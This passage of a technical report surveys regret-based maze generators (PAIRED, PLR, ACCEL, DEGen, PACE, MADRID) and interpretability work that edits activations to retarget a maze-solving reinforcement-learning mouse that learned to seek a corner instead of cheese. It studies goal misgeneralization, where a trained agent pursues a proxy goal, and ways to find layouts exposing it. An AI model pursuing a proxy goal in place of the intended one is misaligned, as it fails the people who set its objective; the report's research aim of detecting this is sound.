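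Suppose the agent has learned to walk straight at the goal. Its regret in the empty room is zero, so the room counts as easy and the program changes it. The first mutation puts a block in the agent's path. If the agent now gets past only one time in five, its regret is 0.75, and the program stores the layout. After some training, the agent can step around a single block and its regret falls back to about zero, so this layout also counts as easy. The second mutation makes the wall longer. Stepping up one row no longer works, so the agent again succeeds only one time in five, and its regret is 0.74.

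The maze only gets harder because the agent learns between mutations. An agent that never learned to get round a block would have a regret of 0.94 after the first mutation and 0.92 after the second, so a search for high regret would not go beyond the first. A generator of this kind should therefore settle on simple failures if the agent is frozen.

Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of changes and tested four checkpoints of the agent on it. All four could solve the maze at generation 27, but by generation 63 only the two most trained did well. Positive value loss differed sharply from regret on the later mazes. The least trained checkpoint had the lowest return, and therefore the highest regret, but the most trained checkpoint had the highest positive value loss. Selecting mazes by this score therefore favors those an agent is about to master over those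 that defeat it.

### When small changes do not add up

ACCEL assumes that a layout a few changes away from a high-regret layout probably has high regret too. Changing old layouts is better than drawing new ones only if this is true, because then one high-regret layout leads to many more.

Searching by small changes can fail, as it does between the straight maze and the detour maze from the start of the report. The mouse that is merely pulled toward the target square T has a regret of 0 in the straight maze and 0.89 in the detour maze. Opening the top of the fourth column and blocking the bottom turns the first maze into the second. After only the first change, the mouse still walks straight to T, and after only the second, nobody can reach T, so its regret is 0 in both cases. A search that scored the maze after every change would find no increase in regret after the first one, whichever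 it tried first. ACCEL takes five steps per round before it scores the result, so it can make both changes, but only by luck.

In ordinary mazes, the assumption seems to hold well enough. When Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the changed layouts with extra random ones and kept the rest of the method the same, the average success rate on 11 test mazes fell from 79 to 58 per cent. Starting from empty rooms rather than random layouts made little difference. On 12 test mazes, ACCEL agents succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts when training began with empty rooms and 88 per cent when it began with random layouts, while PLR agents succeeded in 71 per cent.

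The most impressive result came when the researchers took agents trained on 15-by-15 grids and tested them in random loop-free mazes of 51 by 51. ACCEL agents reached the goal in 53 per cent of attempts and PLR agents in 25 per cent, while all the other methods failed. On a grid of 101 by 101, the rates were 7 to 8 per cent for ACCEL and 4 per cent for PLR. ACCEL agents had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall, which solves any loop-free maze given enough time.

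Changing old layouts also makes the store more uniform. In a small grid with lava instead of walls, Parker-Holder and colleagues measured the share of the highest-scoring layouts that descended from ten ancestors. The share was higher when the store held 4,000 layouts and no fresh ones were introduced than when it held 10,000 and fresh ones were introduced a tenth of the time. The agent trained on the less varied store also did worse in tests. This uniformity adds to the risk that a tester's search returns many versions of a single failure.

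More recent evidence weakens the case that seeking regret improves training. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 methods on five simulated four-legged robots crossing rough terrain. No method was among the best for every robot and every set of test terrain. ACCEL was among the best in 11 of 20 comparisons, while PAIRED was among the best on only one robot.

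Gilewicz and colleagues also tested training on easy random terrain, with no search. On one robot, the Go1, this gave a success rate of 62 per cent on new random terrain, against 54 per cent for ACCEL and 35 per cent for ordinary random terrain. ACCEL did better on unfamiliar types of terrain, with 45 per cent against 39. Much of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from starting with easy layouts, which wouldn't help an agent that has stopped learning. Good training results are only indirect evidence that a generator can find the layouts on which an agent does worst.

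### What the theorems promise

PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL all have mathematical guarantees about training that reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches one, and the adversary and antagonist are making the best possible joint response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, which means that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. If success also always gives clearly more reward than failure, and some policy solves every layout that can be solved, then the protagonist solves them all too.

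A weaker result holds even if the adversary and the antagonist do not coordinate. At any equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every layout. The protagonist could always reduce its regret to zero by copying the antagonist, so at equilibrium its regret cannot be above zero on the layouts the adversary chooses. If its regret were above zero on any other layout, the adversary would switch to that one, so this would not be an equilibrium.

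For PLR, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* considers an agent that trains on regret-maximising layouts with probability *p* and on random ones the rest of the time. At equilibrium, its worst-case regret is within

2(*B*⁺ − *B*⁻)(1 − *p*)

of the lowest achievable, where *B*⁺ and *B*⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and *p* is one half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. It reaches zero only when *p* is 1. This is the reason robust PLR never trains on its fresh random layouts, and the guarantee carries over to ACCEL. The proof assumes that the generator maximises true regret, whereas both programs use estimates.

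All these results assume that training reaches an equilibrium, and none shows that it will. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED probably won't reach one. Its agent and generator are both neural networks, and no known result guarantees convergence for an objective of that kind. Monette and colleagues give the area's first proof of convergence, for a simpler generator that only adjusts the probabilities of a fixed list of layouts and gets a bonus for spreading probability across them. The proof guarantees a policy that small adjustments cannot noticeably improve, but that policy may still be far from the best one. The version they run in practice drops some of the proof's assumptions, including the fixed list.

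The theorems' guarantees concern what an agent would become through training, so they don't apply to an agent under test, which is frozen. The theorems also don't guarantee that a tester's search will find that agent's worst layouts, because the proofs assume an equilibrium, at which the generator has by definition already found them.

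## From 2022: editing a maze agent's target and testing it on random mazes

The researchers who edited maze agents started from work on goal misgeneralization and did not use layout generators like PAIRED. They studied a mouse agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained, which had learned to go to the wrong place.

### A mouse that learned to go to the corner

In Procgen's maze game, a mouse looks for cheese that is normally placed at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the top right, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region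 was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

In a related experiment, a mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This figure excludes mazes where the mouse had to cross the red line to get to the gem, presumably because the walls forced it to reach the line first, whichever object it preferred.

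Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five region. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, always starting in the bottom-left corner. When the cheese is outside the training region, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, and in a few mazes it reaches neither.

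### What decides between cheese and corner

In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and then split. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the place where the routes split. In the detour maze from the start of the report, it is the middle of the top row, where the mouse can turn down to the cheese or carry on to the corner.

They drew 10,000 seeds at random from the first million (a seed is the number Procgen uses to generate a layout) and ran the mouse once in each maze. They discarded mazes with no decision square and mazes with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these.

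They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The model used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The longer any of the three distances was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. On held-out mazes, the model was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the three distances eliminates a little over a third of the errors made by that guess. The mouse picks its actions partly at random, so no model could predict every run.

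Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal and that the maze influences which one it pursues. The regression is good evidence that the choice isn't random, but weaker evidence for two separate goals. A single habit of heading up and right, which nearby cheese can interrupt, would probably produce similar numbers.

The third distance is the most interesting, because an agent that plans its route should respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to how close the cheese looks through a wall. The researchers conclude in their main text that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the mouse's pursuit of it, but they are more cautious in the appendix, with good reason. Leaving this distance out only lowers the accuracy to 81.7 per cent, and it is closely correlated with the number of steps. They also fitted the model to 13 networks with different training regions.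 The other two distances discouraged cheese-seeking in all 13, but this one did so in only nine, with no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

### Procgen's mazes have no loops

Mini and colleagues confirm that the mazes from Procgen's Kruskal generator have no loops or islands. According to the code's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, the mazes' sizes are spread evenly from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. Another Procgen game, Chaser, does have loops. Cobbe and colleagues write that its generator starts with a Kruskal maze and removes walls until there are no dead ends. Giving a dead end a second exit creates a loop, and the University of Illinois' *Maze Creation* recommends this as an easy method.

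The mazes also follow a fixed pattern. If rows and columns are numbered from 0, squares whose row and column numbers are both even are always open, and squares where both are odd are always walls. The generator only selects which of the remaining squares to open. The straight maze and the detour maze both fit this pattern.

Only one direct route leads to each square in these mazes, so they can't be used to test whether an edited mouse would choose the shorter of two routes to its target. They also don't suit a search that changes one square at a time, because blocking an open in-between square cuts the maze in two and opening a blocked one creates a loop. The mouse saw neither kind of maze in training, so if it fails on one, the unfamiliar structure may be the cause. To keep the maze connected and free of loops, a search has to open one in-between square and block another in the same step.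 The detour maze differs from the straight maze by one such swap.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out roughly like the picture of the maze. About halfway through the mouse's network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found 11 whose pattern moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, for example, the positive numbers are where the cheese is.

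A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so they tested the 11 channels by resampling:

1. Run the network on a second maze and save the activations of the 11 channels.
2. Run the network on the first maze, with the mouse at the decision square, but replace those 11 channels with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the mouse's most likely action has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference, whatever that maze's walls look like. Using activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the action. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was elsewhere.

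The 40 per cent figure is convincing. 100 per cent would be unrealistic, because the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one, and the mouse often ignores distant cheese anyway. The 11 per cent figure shows that the channels also carry some information about other things, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also ran a broader version on the first 30 seeds, measuring the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square. The change was 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 1.26 per cent with it elsewhere. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The researchers admit these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. However, most squares in a maze are corridors with only one sensible way forward, so the average can be small even when the mouse reverses its decision at the one junction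 that matters.

### Moving the target with one number

Mini and colleagues retargeted the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to their chosen square. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edit, much as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores cheese. The edit is also imprecise, because a channel has only 256 positions for the game grid's 625 squares, so each activation covers about two and a half squares.

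They measured the effect with the normalised path probability. Suppose the direct route from the start to the target takes *t* steps, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action at step *i*. Then

*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *pₜ*)^(1/*t*).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the route. Taking the *t*-th root keeps a target from scoring lower just because it is distant.

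In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

If a mouse with a score of 0.695 has that probability of moving correctly at every step, it walks directly to a target four steps away 23 per cent of the time, and to one twelve steps away 1.3 per cent of the time. It may still get there indirectly, because it can undo a wrong step and standing still only delays it. The score is therefore not the percentage of runs in which the mouse reaches the target.

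The score can also be fairly high when the mouse is almost certain to go the wrong way. Suppose a twelve-step route has one junction where the mouse has to turn off towards the target, and the mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.01 at the junction and 0.99 at each of the other eleven steps. It would nearly always walk past the turning, but its score would be 0.675, which is above the average for the edit to channel 55.

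Control was weaker in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, partly because the unedited mouse rarely visits those squares either. The researchers divided the edited mouse's score by the unedited mouse's and found that the edit helped at every distance. One of them estimated offhand that in the largest mazes, with the real cheese left in the top right, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14 per cent of the time. Nobody had tested this estimate, but it is a better guide than the path probability to how often the mouse would arrive.

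### The mazes behind the averages

The tests of Mini and colleagues used different sets of mazes, and only some of them had cheese:

| Test | Mazes | Cheese in the maze? | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting cheese or corner | 5,239 left from 10,000 random seeds | Yes, outside the training region | Whether the mouse reached the cheese |
| Resampling at the decision square | 200 | Yes | Most likely action |
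| Resampling at every open square | First 30 seeds | Yes | Average change in action probabilities |
| Retargeting | First 100 seeds | No | Path probability to every open square |

The researchers removed the cheese from the retargeting mazes to make the measurements less noisy. This also made the task easier, because the edit only had to overcome the mouse's habit of going to the top right, and not its attraction to real cheese. They showed a few mazes where the retargeted mouse ignored real cheese, but as illustrations rather than as a measured success rate.

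The researchers had also tuned the strength of the edit by hand on seed 0, one of the 100 test mazes. If the training run kept Procgen's default of numbering layouts from seed 0, its 100,000 layouts covered all the test seeds, and the mouse may have seen these mazes before. This probably matters little for a network trained on so many mazes, but a stricter test would use seeds from outside the training range.

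The researchers tried every open square in every maze as a target, which gives about 13,500 combinations of maze and target if the maze sizes were evenly spread. They averaged the results by position or by distance from the route to the corner. These averages show roughly which parts of a maze are hard to reach, but they combine targets that have the same distance and very different walls around them. The averages over all open squares also include squares on the route to the corner, which the mouse would tend to pass without any edit. Sorting the 13,500 results from worst to best would be an easy first step towards finding the layouts that defeat the edit.

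A later experiment on the same network shows how much a maze-by-maze comparison can add. Another researcher built two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. By comparing the network's activations in the two mazes, the researcher found a channel near the output that pushes the mouse upward. The researcher then set this channel to zero and ran the edited and unedited mouse in 1,000 15-by-15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner.

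The unedited mouse found the cheese in 40 per cent of these mazes and the edited mouse in 52 per cent. Only the edited mouse succeeded in 15.7 per cent of the mazes, and only the unedited mouse in 3.5 per cent, or 35 mazes. Some of the edited mouse's failures in those 35 may be bad luck, since the mouse acts partly at random. Repeating the runs would show in which of them the edit lowers the success rate.

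### A goal, or a belief about the cheese?

Soon after the researchers published their first results in 2023, a reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could just as well encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese, as the mouse's belief should, whereas the mouse's goal should stay the same.

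One of the researchers replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" they meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that do not look like motivation, such as noting where the cheese is. The researchers also argued that the 11 channels are not just copies of one belief, because different channels seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

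The reader accepted that motivation is made of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent, because an agent that makes complicated plans might respond unpredictably to a false belief. The researcher agreed, and said the purpose of the work was to understand how networks come to have motivations, not to control advanced AI in this way.

Another of their experiments supports the reader. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" for a maze by running the network on the starting position with and without the cheese, then subtracting the activations without it from those with it. They subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, though not in seed 7, the mouse behaved just as it did when the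 researchers hid the cheese. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it made no difference. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

We would expect these results if the vector carries the information "there is cheese here". Subtracting the vector makes the mouse act as if there were no cheese, and adding it changes nothing because the mouse already has that information. If the vector carried a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, and the vector should have worked wherever the cheese was.

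The belief interpretation explains the main results at least as well as the goal interpretation does, though that doesn't prove it.

The experiments show that the researchers could change where the mouse went, but none of them shows a change in how the network uses the cheese's position.

The researchers also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an altered copy in which the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse to the top right, and subtracting it had no effect. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. That would be closer to changing a goal, but the altered maze also has a different path, so the vector may only encode that the corner is open.

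### Later edits and the layouts used to test them

The mouse has only one rewarded object to find, but a more recent study looked at an agent with several. It used Heist, another Procgen game built on Kruskal mazes, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on an unlimited supply of layouts.

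The researchers tested their edits in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms, so the agent could go straight to any object. The unedited agent took the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one late layer, it went to the green key in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only in 52 per cent. In another test they set the activations for three of the arms to zero, and the agent went to the fourth arm every time.

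The researchers explain the first result by noting that, in a normal game, strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. If so, the edit may have changed the network's record of the agent's progress rather than its goals, which is the belief objection again. The researchers also caution that the edit may not work through the same pathway as the agent's ordinary choices.

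The cross-shaped maze is a good test of which object the agent prefers, but it reveals little about whether the agent can find its way to the new target, because no arm requires a detour. An agent that only moved in the direction of the green key would do just as well.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, used an even simpler layout, in which two equally long routes lead from the start S to the goal G:

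```
.  .  .
S  #  G
.  .  .
```

They wanted to make a trained agent prefer the top route without retraining it. Methods that subtract one set of activations from another, as the cheese vector does, had almost no effect because the agent chooses its route at S, where it sees the same thing whichever way it is about to go. Its activations there are identical for both routes, so subtracting them gives zero. Activations from later squares differ, but they reflect where the agent has already gone. The cheese vector avoids this problem because adding or removing cheese changes what the agent sees at the start.

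Poupart and colleagues instead asked which change in the activations would make the agent's better choices more likely. They ran the unedited agent 20 times, scoring each run +1 if it succeeded by the top route and −1 if it succeeded by the bottom route. From these runs they computed

*v* = average of (*Gₜ* − *b*) · ∇ₕ log π(*aₜ* | *oₜ*).

Here *Gₜ* is the score that followed the action *aₜ*, *b* is the average score, and *oₜ* is what the agent saw. The last term is the direction of change in the activations *h* that makes *aₜ* more likely. The vector *v* therefore favours actions that led to the top route and disfavours those that led to the bottom one. The researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations at every step, and can stop at any time.

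This raised the probability of taking the top route from 0.43 to 0.82. A vector for the opposite preference raised the probability of the bottom route from 0.57 to 0.83. The average path became only slightly longer, so the agent could still find its way. (They also tried the method on chess puzzles and simulated football.)

They fitted and tested the vector on separate runs, but all in the same grid. The agent may have acquired a preference for the top route, or only a tendency to press "up". Their square-by-square figures, for a version fitted on one example of each route, are some evidence for a tendency to press "up". At S, the probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. But it also rose from 0.05 to 0.19 in the top-right square, where the agent should go down to the goal and up leads nowhere. A test in a grid where the top route begins with a step down would distinguish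 the two explanations.

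## From 2024: doubts about the scores that guide the search

A search can only find the mazes that its score ranks highly. Robust PLR and ACCEL rank mazes by an estimate of regret, usually positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo. In 2024, researchers at Oxford found that these estimates mostly do not rank mazes the way actual regret would.

### What the common estimates pick out

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, ran their check in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot drives to a goal without hitting walls. The robot's laser scanner has a range of six metres, so the robot rarely senses the whole layout. The researchers ran their best agent trained with PLR on random layouts. They picked 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They then ran the agent on the selected layouts again and compared the scores with the success rates.

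On solvable layouts, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate should fall too, but maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly. Positive value loss tended to be higher on layouts that the agent solved some of the time, but it varied so much that many layouts the agent had already mastered scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because both estimates depend on its predictions of the return, and these are poor when a robot senses little of its surroundings. The cheese-seeking mouse sees the whole maze, so the problem may be milder there.

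The correlations are weak, and the layouts the programs stored are stronger evidence. PLR and ACCEL were both supposed to store layouts on which the agent did badly, but its success rate, averaged over training, was about 85 per cent on PLR's stored layouts and 94 to 97 per cent on ACCEL's.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with learnability, a score that other researchers had proposed. If the agent solves a layout with probability *p*, its learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement. The table compares learnability with regret on a solvable layout where success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discount.

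| Success rate *p* | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) | Regret 1 − *p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In grid mazes, their training method, Sampling For Learnability, draws 25,000 random layouts, runs the agent on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 100 updates, half the training layouts come from this set and half are new random ones. It then repeats the process. In JaxNav, the average success rate on the layouts it kept was 59 per cent.

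To compare the trained agents, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable layouts, ran each agent ten times on each, and selected the small percentage on which that agent did worst. They then ran the agent again on those layouts and reported only the new results. This corrects for bad luck, which makes some layouts look harder than they are. For example, an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every layout would succeed in only about 58 per cent of its first attempts on the 100 layouts with its worst results. On a second run, it would succeed in about 90 per cent. Any search that keeps the worst of many noisy results needs a retest like this.

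In JaxNav and in grid mazes, agents trained on learnable layouts did better than agents trained with other methods when each was tested on the layouts it handled worst. Average performance over all layouts differed much less between methods.

Another comparison suggests that regret itself was a sound target. The researchers trained agents with the score 1 − *p* and let the program draw only solvable layouts, which makes the score nearly equal to regret. In JaxNav, this was the only method to match learnability on both the worst layouts and hand-made ones. When the program could also draw unsolvable layouts, the same score did badly because it favoured them.

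Others have adopted learnability for training. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use it to choose among training environments that a language model writes as code.

Learnability has an obvious defect as a score for finding failures. A mouse that is merely pulled toward the target square T never reaches it in the detour maze, so that maze's learnability is zero, the same as for a maze the mouse always solves. Learnability also gives equal scores to a layout where the agent fails nine times in ten and one where it fails once in ten.

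### DEGen: building the maze while the agent walks

Three of Rutherford's co-authors returned to the problem in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, which proposes a new generator and a new estimate of regret.

The generator, DEGen, starts with an empty plan of the maze. Before each of the agent's moves, it fills in any squares that have just entered the agent's view, which is a five-by-five patch in front of the agent. Unlike PAIRED's adversary, DEGen receives part of its reward after each move, so it can more easily learn which choices helped. It also doesn't waste choices on squares the agent never sees.

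This depends on the agent having a limited view. Mini and colleagues' mouse sees the whole maze before its first move, so the generator would have to finish the maze in advance and would lose most of its advantage.

The new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, is high when an agent reaches a promising position and then wastes it. Suppose that nothing in the maze is random, that reaching the goal is the only reward, and that the value function *V* is exactly right. Then, for any path *s*₀, *s*₁, … that the agent takes before reaching the goal,

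regret ≥ max γ^*t* · *V*(*sₜ*) − *V*(*s*₀),

where the maximum runs over the steps of the path. The bound holds because a better agent could walk the same path to *sₜ* and do at least as well from there. If the agent's expected return is 0.4 at the start and 0.9 at some later square, its regret is at least 0.5 (ignoring the discount).

In practice the program has to learn *V*, and one prediction that is much too high would spoil the bound. The program therefore splits the comparison into many shorter stretches of the path. It subtracts the value at the end of each stretch from the highest value predicted during it, then averages the results. If the agent's prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.1, positive value loss counts the rise, while the new estimate counts the fall, which is closer to regret.

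Predictions can also be too high in a maze that nobody can solve. To keep such mazes out, the program sets the score to zero for any layout that the agent has never solved. That also removes every solvable layout on which the agent always fails. (A tester with a shortest-path program could check directly whether a maze has a solution.)

The researchers tested the methods on mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, so few of them help it learn to open the door. In the eight hand-made test mazes, the door blocks the way to the goal. The table shows the average success rate on those eight mazes after training on mazes of three sizes, with all three methods using the new estimate.

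| Size of training mazes | DEGen | PLR | ACCEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 by 13 | 93% | 84% | 90% |
| 17 by 17 | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| 21 by 21 | 80% | 43% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that methods relying on random layouts fail as mazes grow, because useful layouts become too rare to find by chance. The results for the largest mazes support this, but PLR still equalled DEGen at 17 by 17. The fall from the first row to the second is hard to interpret because agents in the two larger maze sizes had half as many training updates. DEGen also takes about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for PLR.

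In the 13-by-13 mazes, PLR agents trained with the old estimates did worse than agents trained on random layouts. They succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts with maximum Monte Carlo and 3 per cent with positive value loss, compared with 52 per cent for random layouts. But the new estimate did worse in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where ACCEL solved 21 per cent of test levels with it and 51 per cent with maximum Monte Carlo. The researchers suggest that most solvable Sokoban levels are hard anyway, so selecting hard ones adds little.

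PAIRED failed in the key mazes because its antagonist trains on the same layouts as the protagonist. If neither has learned to use a key, both fail when the door blocks the way. The measured regret is then zero, so the generator gets no reward for building such mazes. This problem matters for anyone measuring regret with a reference agent.

### PACE: how far would a layout move the parameters?

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, drop regret altogether. Their program runs the agent on a layout, makes a trial training update, measures how far the network's parameters moved, and stores the layout if the change was large. With θ for the parameters and α for the step size, the score is

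*S* = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α.

If *g* is the direction in which the expected return rises fastest, a small update moves the parameters by α*g* and raises the return by about α‖*g*‖². The squared length of this move is α²‖*g*‖², so dividing it by α gives the expected improvement. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real training updates do not meet these assumptions. Random errors in the estimate of *g* also move the parameters, so a layout may score highly without teaching the agent much.

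In the simplest case, the agent has a single parameter θ, solves the layout with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)), and earns 1 for success. The slope of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the PACE score is α*p*²(1 − *p*)², which ranks layouts in the same order as learnability. The score is zero when the agent always fails. Real networks are far more complicated, but an agent that never receives a reward usually has little to learn from, so PACE probably also misses many of the layouts a tester wants.

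PACE did well as a training method. On 12 hand-made mazes, its agents had an average success rate of 83 per cent, compared with 70 for PLR, 65 for both robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60 for random layouts. The researchers had chosen PACE's settings by its results on those same 12 mazes, which probably inflated its score. On random 51-by-51 mazes, PACE agents succeeded 72 per cent of the time, well ahead of the others. The researchers did not compare PACE with learnability or DEGen.

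They also trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with a large random world. The average reward was 31.2 for PACE, 27.7 for random layouts, and between 22.7 and 25.4 for the established methods PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL. All three established methods did worse than random layouts, which involve no search, and this is further reason to distrust the scores that guide their searches.

### Searching for the failures of a finished agent

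Researchers designed all these scores to choose training layouts. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) built MADRID, which searches for failures instead. Like the 2018 method, it used a frozen agent and an optimiser, but it sought high regret rather than low reward.

The agent was TiZero, which had trained for 45 days to play simulated football with eleven players a side. A layout consisted of the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The researchers measured regret with 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game. For each layout, TiZero first played against itself for 128 steps. Then a reference policy replaced TiZero on one team, and the two played from the same positions. A goal for that team counted as 1, a goal against it as −1 and no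 goal as 0. The estimated regret was the reference policy's result minus TiZero's result for the same team in self-play, averaged over four repeats.

As in PAIRED, another player's success shows that the layout is not to blame for the failure.

MADRID also spreads its search across the pitch, which it divides into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. It keeps the highest-regret layout found for each combination of cell and reference policy. In every round, the program picks a stored layout, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and measures the regret again. The new layout replaces the one in its cell if its regret is higher. This only partly addresses the risk that a search returns many copies of one failure, because two layouts with the ball in different places may still expose the same mistake.

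Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that the average estimated regret on purely random layouts was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference policies. A version that kept the best layout in each cell but always drew new ones at random did almost as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, so changing old layouts helped. In about 90 per cent of the layouts MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70 per cent it scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. Later versions of TiZero exposed more serious failures than earlier ones.

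Samvelyan then watched the layouts with the highest regret and described several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, while the reference policies ran on and scored.
- It shot into its own goal.
- Three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who simply walked past them with the ball.
- It shot from narrow angles when moving towards the centre would have given it a better chance.
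- It did not pass to teammates in better positions, although even the simple bots did.

Random testing had correctly shown that TiZero was the stronger player overall, but it had not revealed these weaknesses. Some of the starting positions may never arise in a real match. The size of the regret is also uncertain, because football in this simulator is partly random and keeping the highest of many four-game averages exaggerates regret unless someone replays the chosen layouts.

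The reference policies also limit the search. If every earlier version of TiZero and all three bots make the same mistake, the estimated regret is zero and MADRID misses it, much as PAIRED missed the locked doors. MADRID also measures regret only in goals scored and conceded, which doesn't distinguish an agent that plays football badly from one that has learned to pursue something else, so Samvelyan had to watch the games to find out what had gone wrong.

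## 2025: regret search finds layouts that separate a goal from its proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in MADRID's scores by using mazes where they knew both the goal they rewarded and the wrong goal an agent was likely to learn instead. This let them score each agent under both goals. They trained simulated mice on mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner, and tested whether a search for high regret would find the rare mazes where it was elsewhere. This is the closest experiment so far to a search for layouts that defeat an edited agent.

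### Distinguishing layouts

Write R for the true goal, which earns the reward in training, and P for the proxy goal. A layout θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under P is also optimal under R:

arg max Vᴾ(π; θ) ⊆ arg max Vᴿ(π; θ).

A layout is distinguishing, with margin *C*, if at least one policy that is optimal under P has a regret above *C* under R.

A layout is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest route to the corner is then also the shortest route to the cheese. A layout where walls cut the cheese off completely is also non-distinguishing, wherever the cheese is, because every policy scores zero under R.

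The definition treats the two goals differently, as the detour maze from the start of the report shows. Its only route from the start to the cheese passes through the top-left corner, so a mouse that takes the shortest route to the cheese also reaches the corner as fast as possible. But a mouse that only wants to reach the corner can stop there and never get the cheese, so the maze is distinguishing. If the corner were the true goal and the cheese the proxy, the maze would be non-distinguishing.

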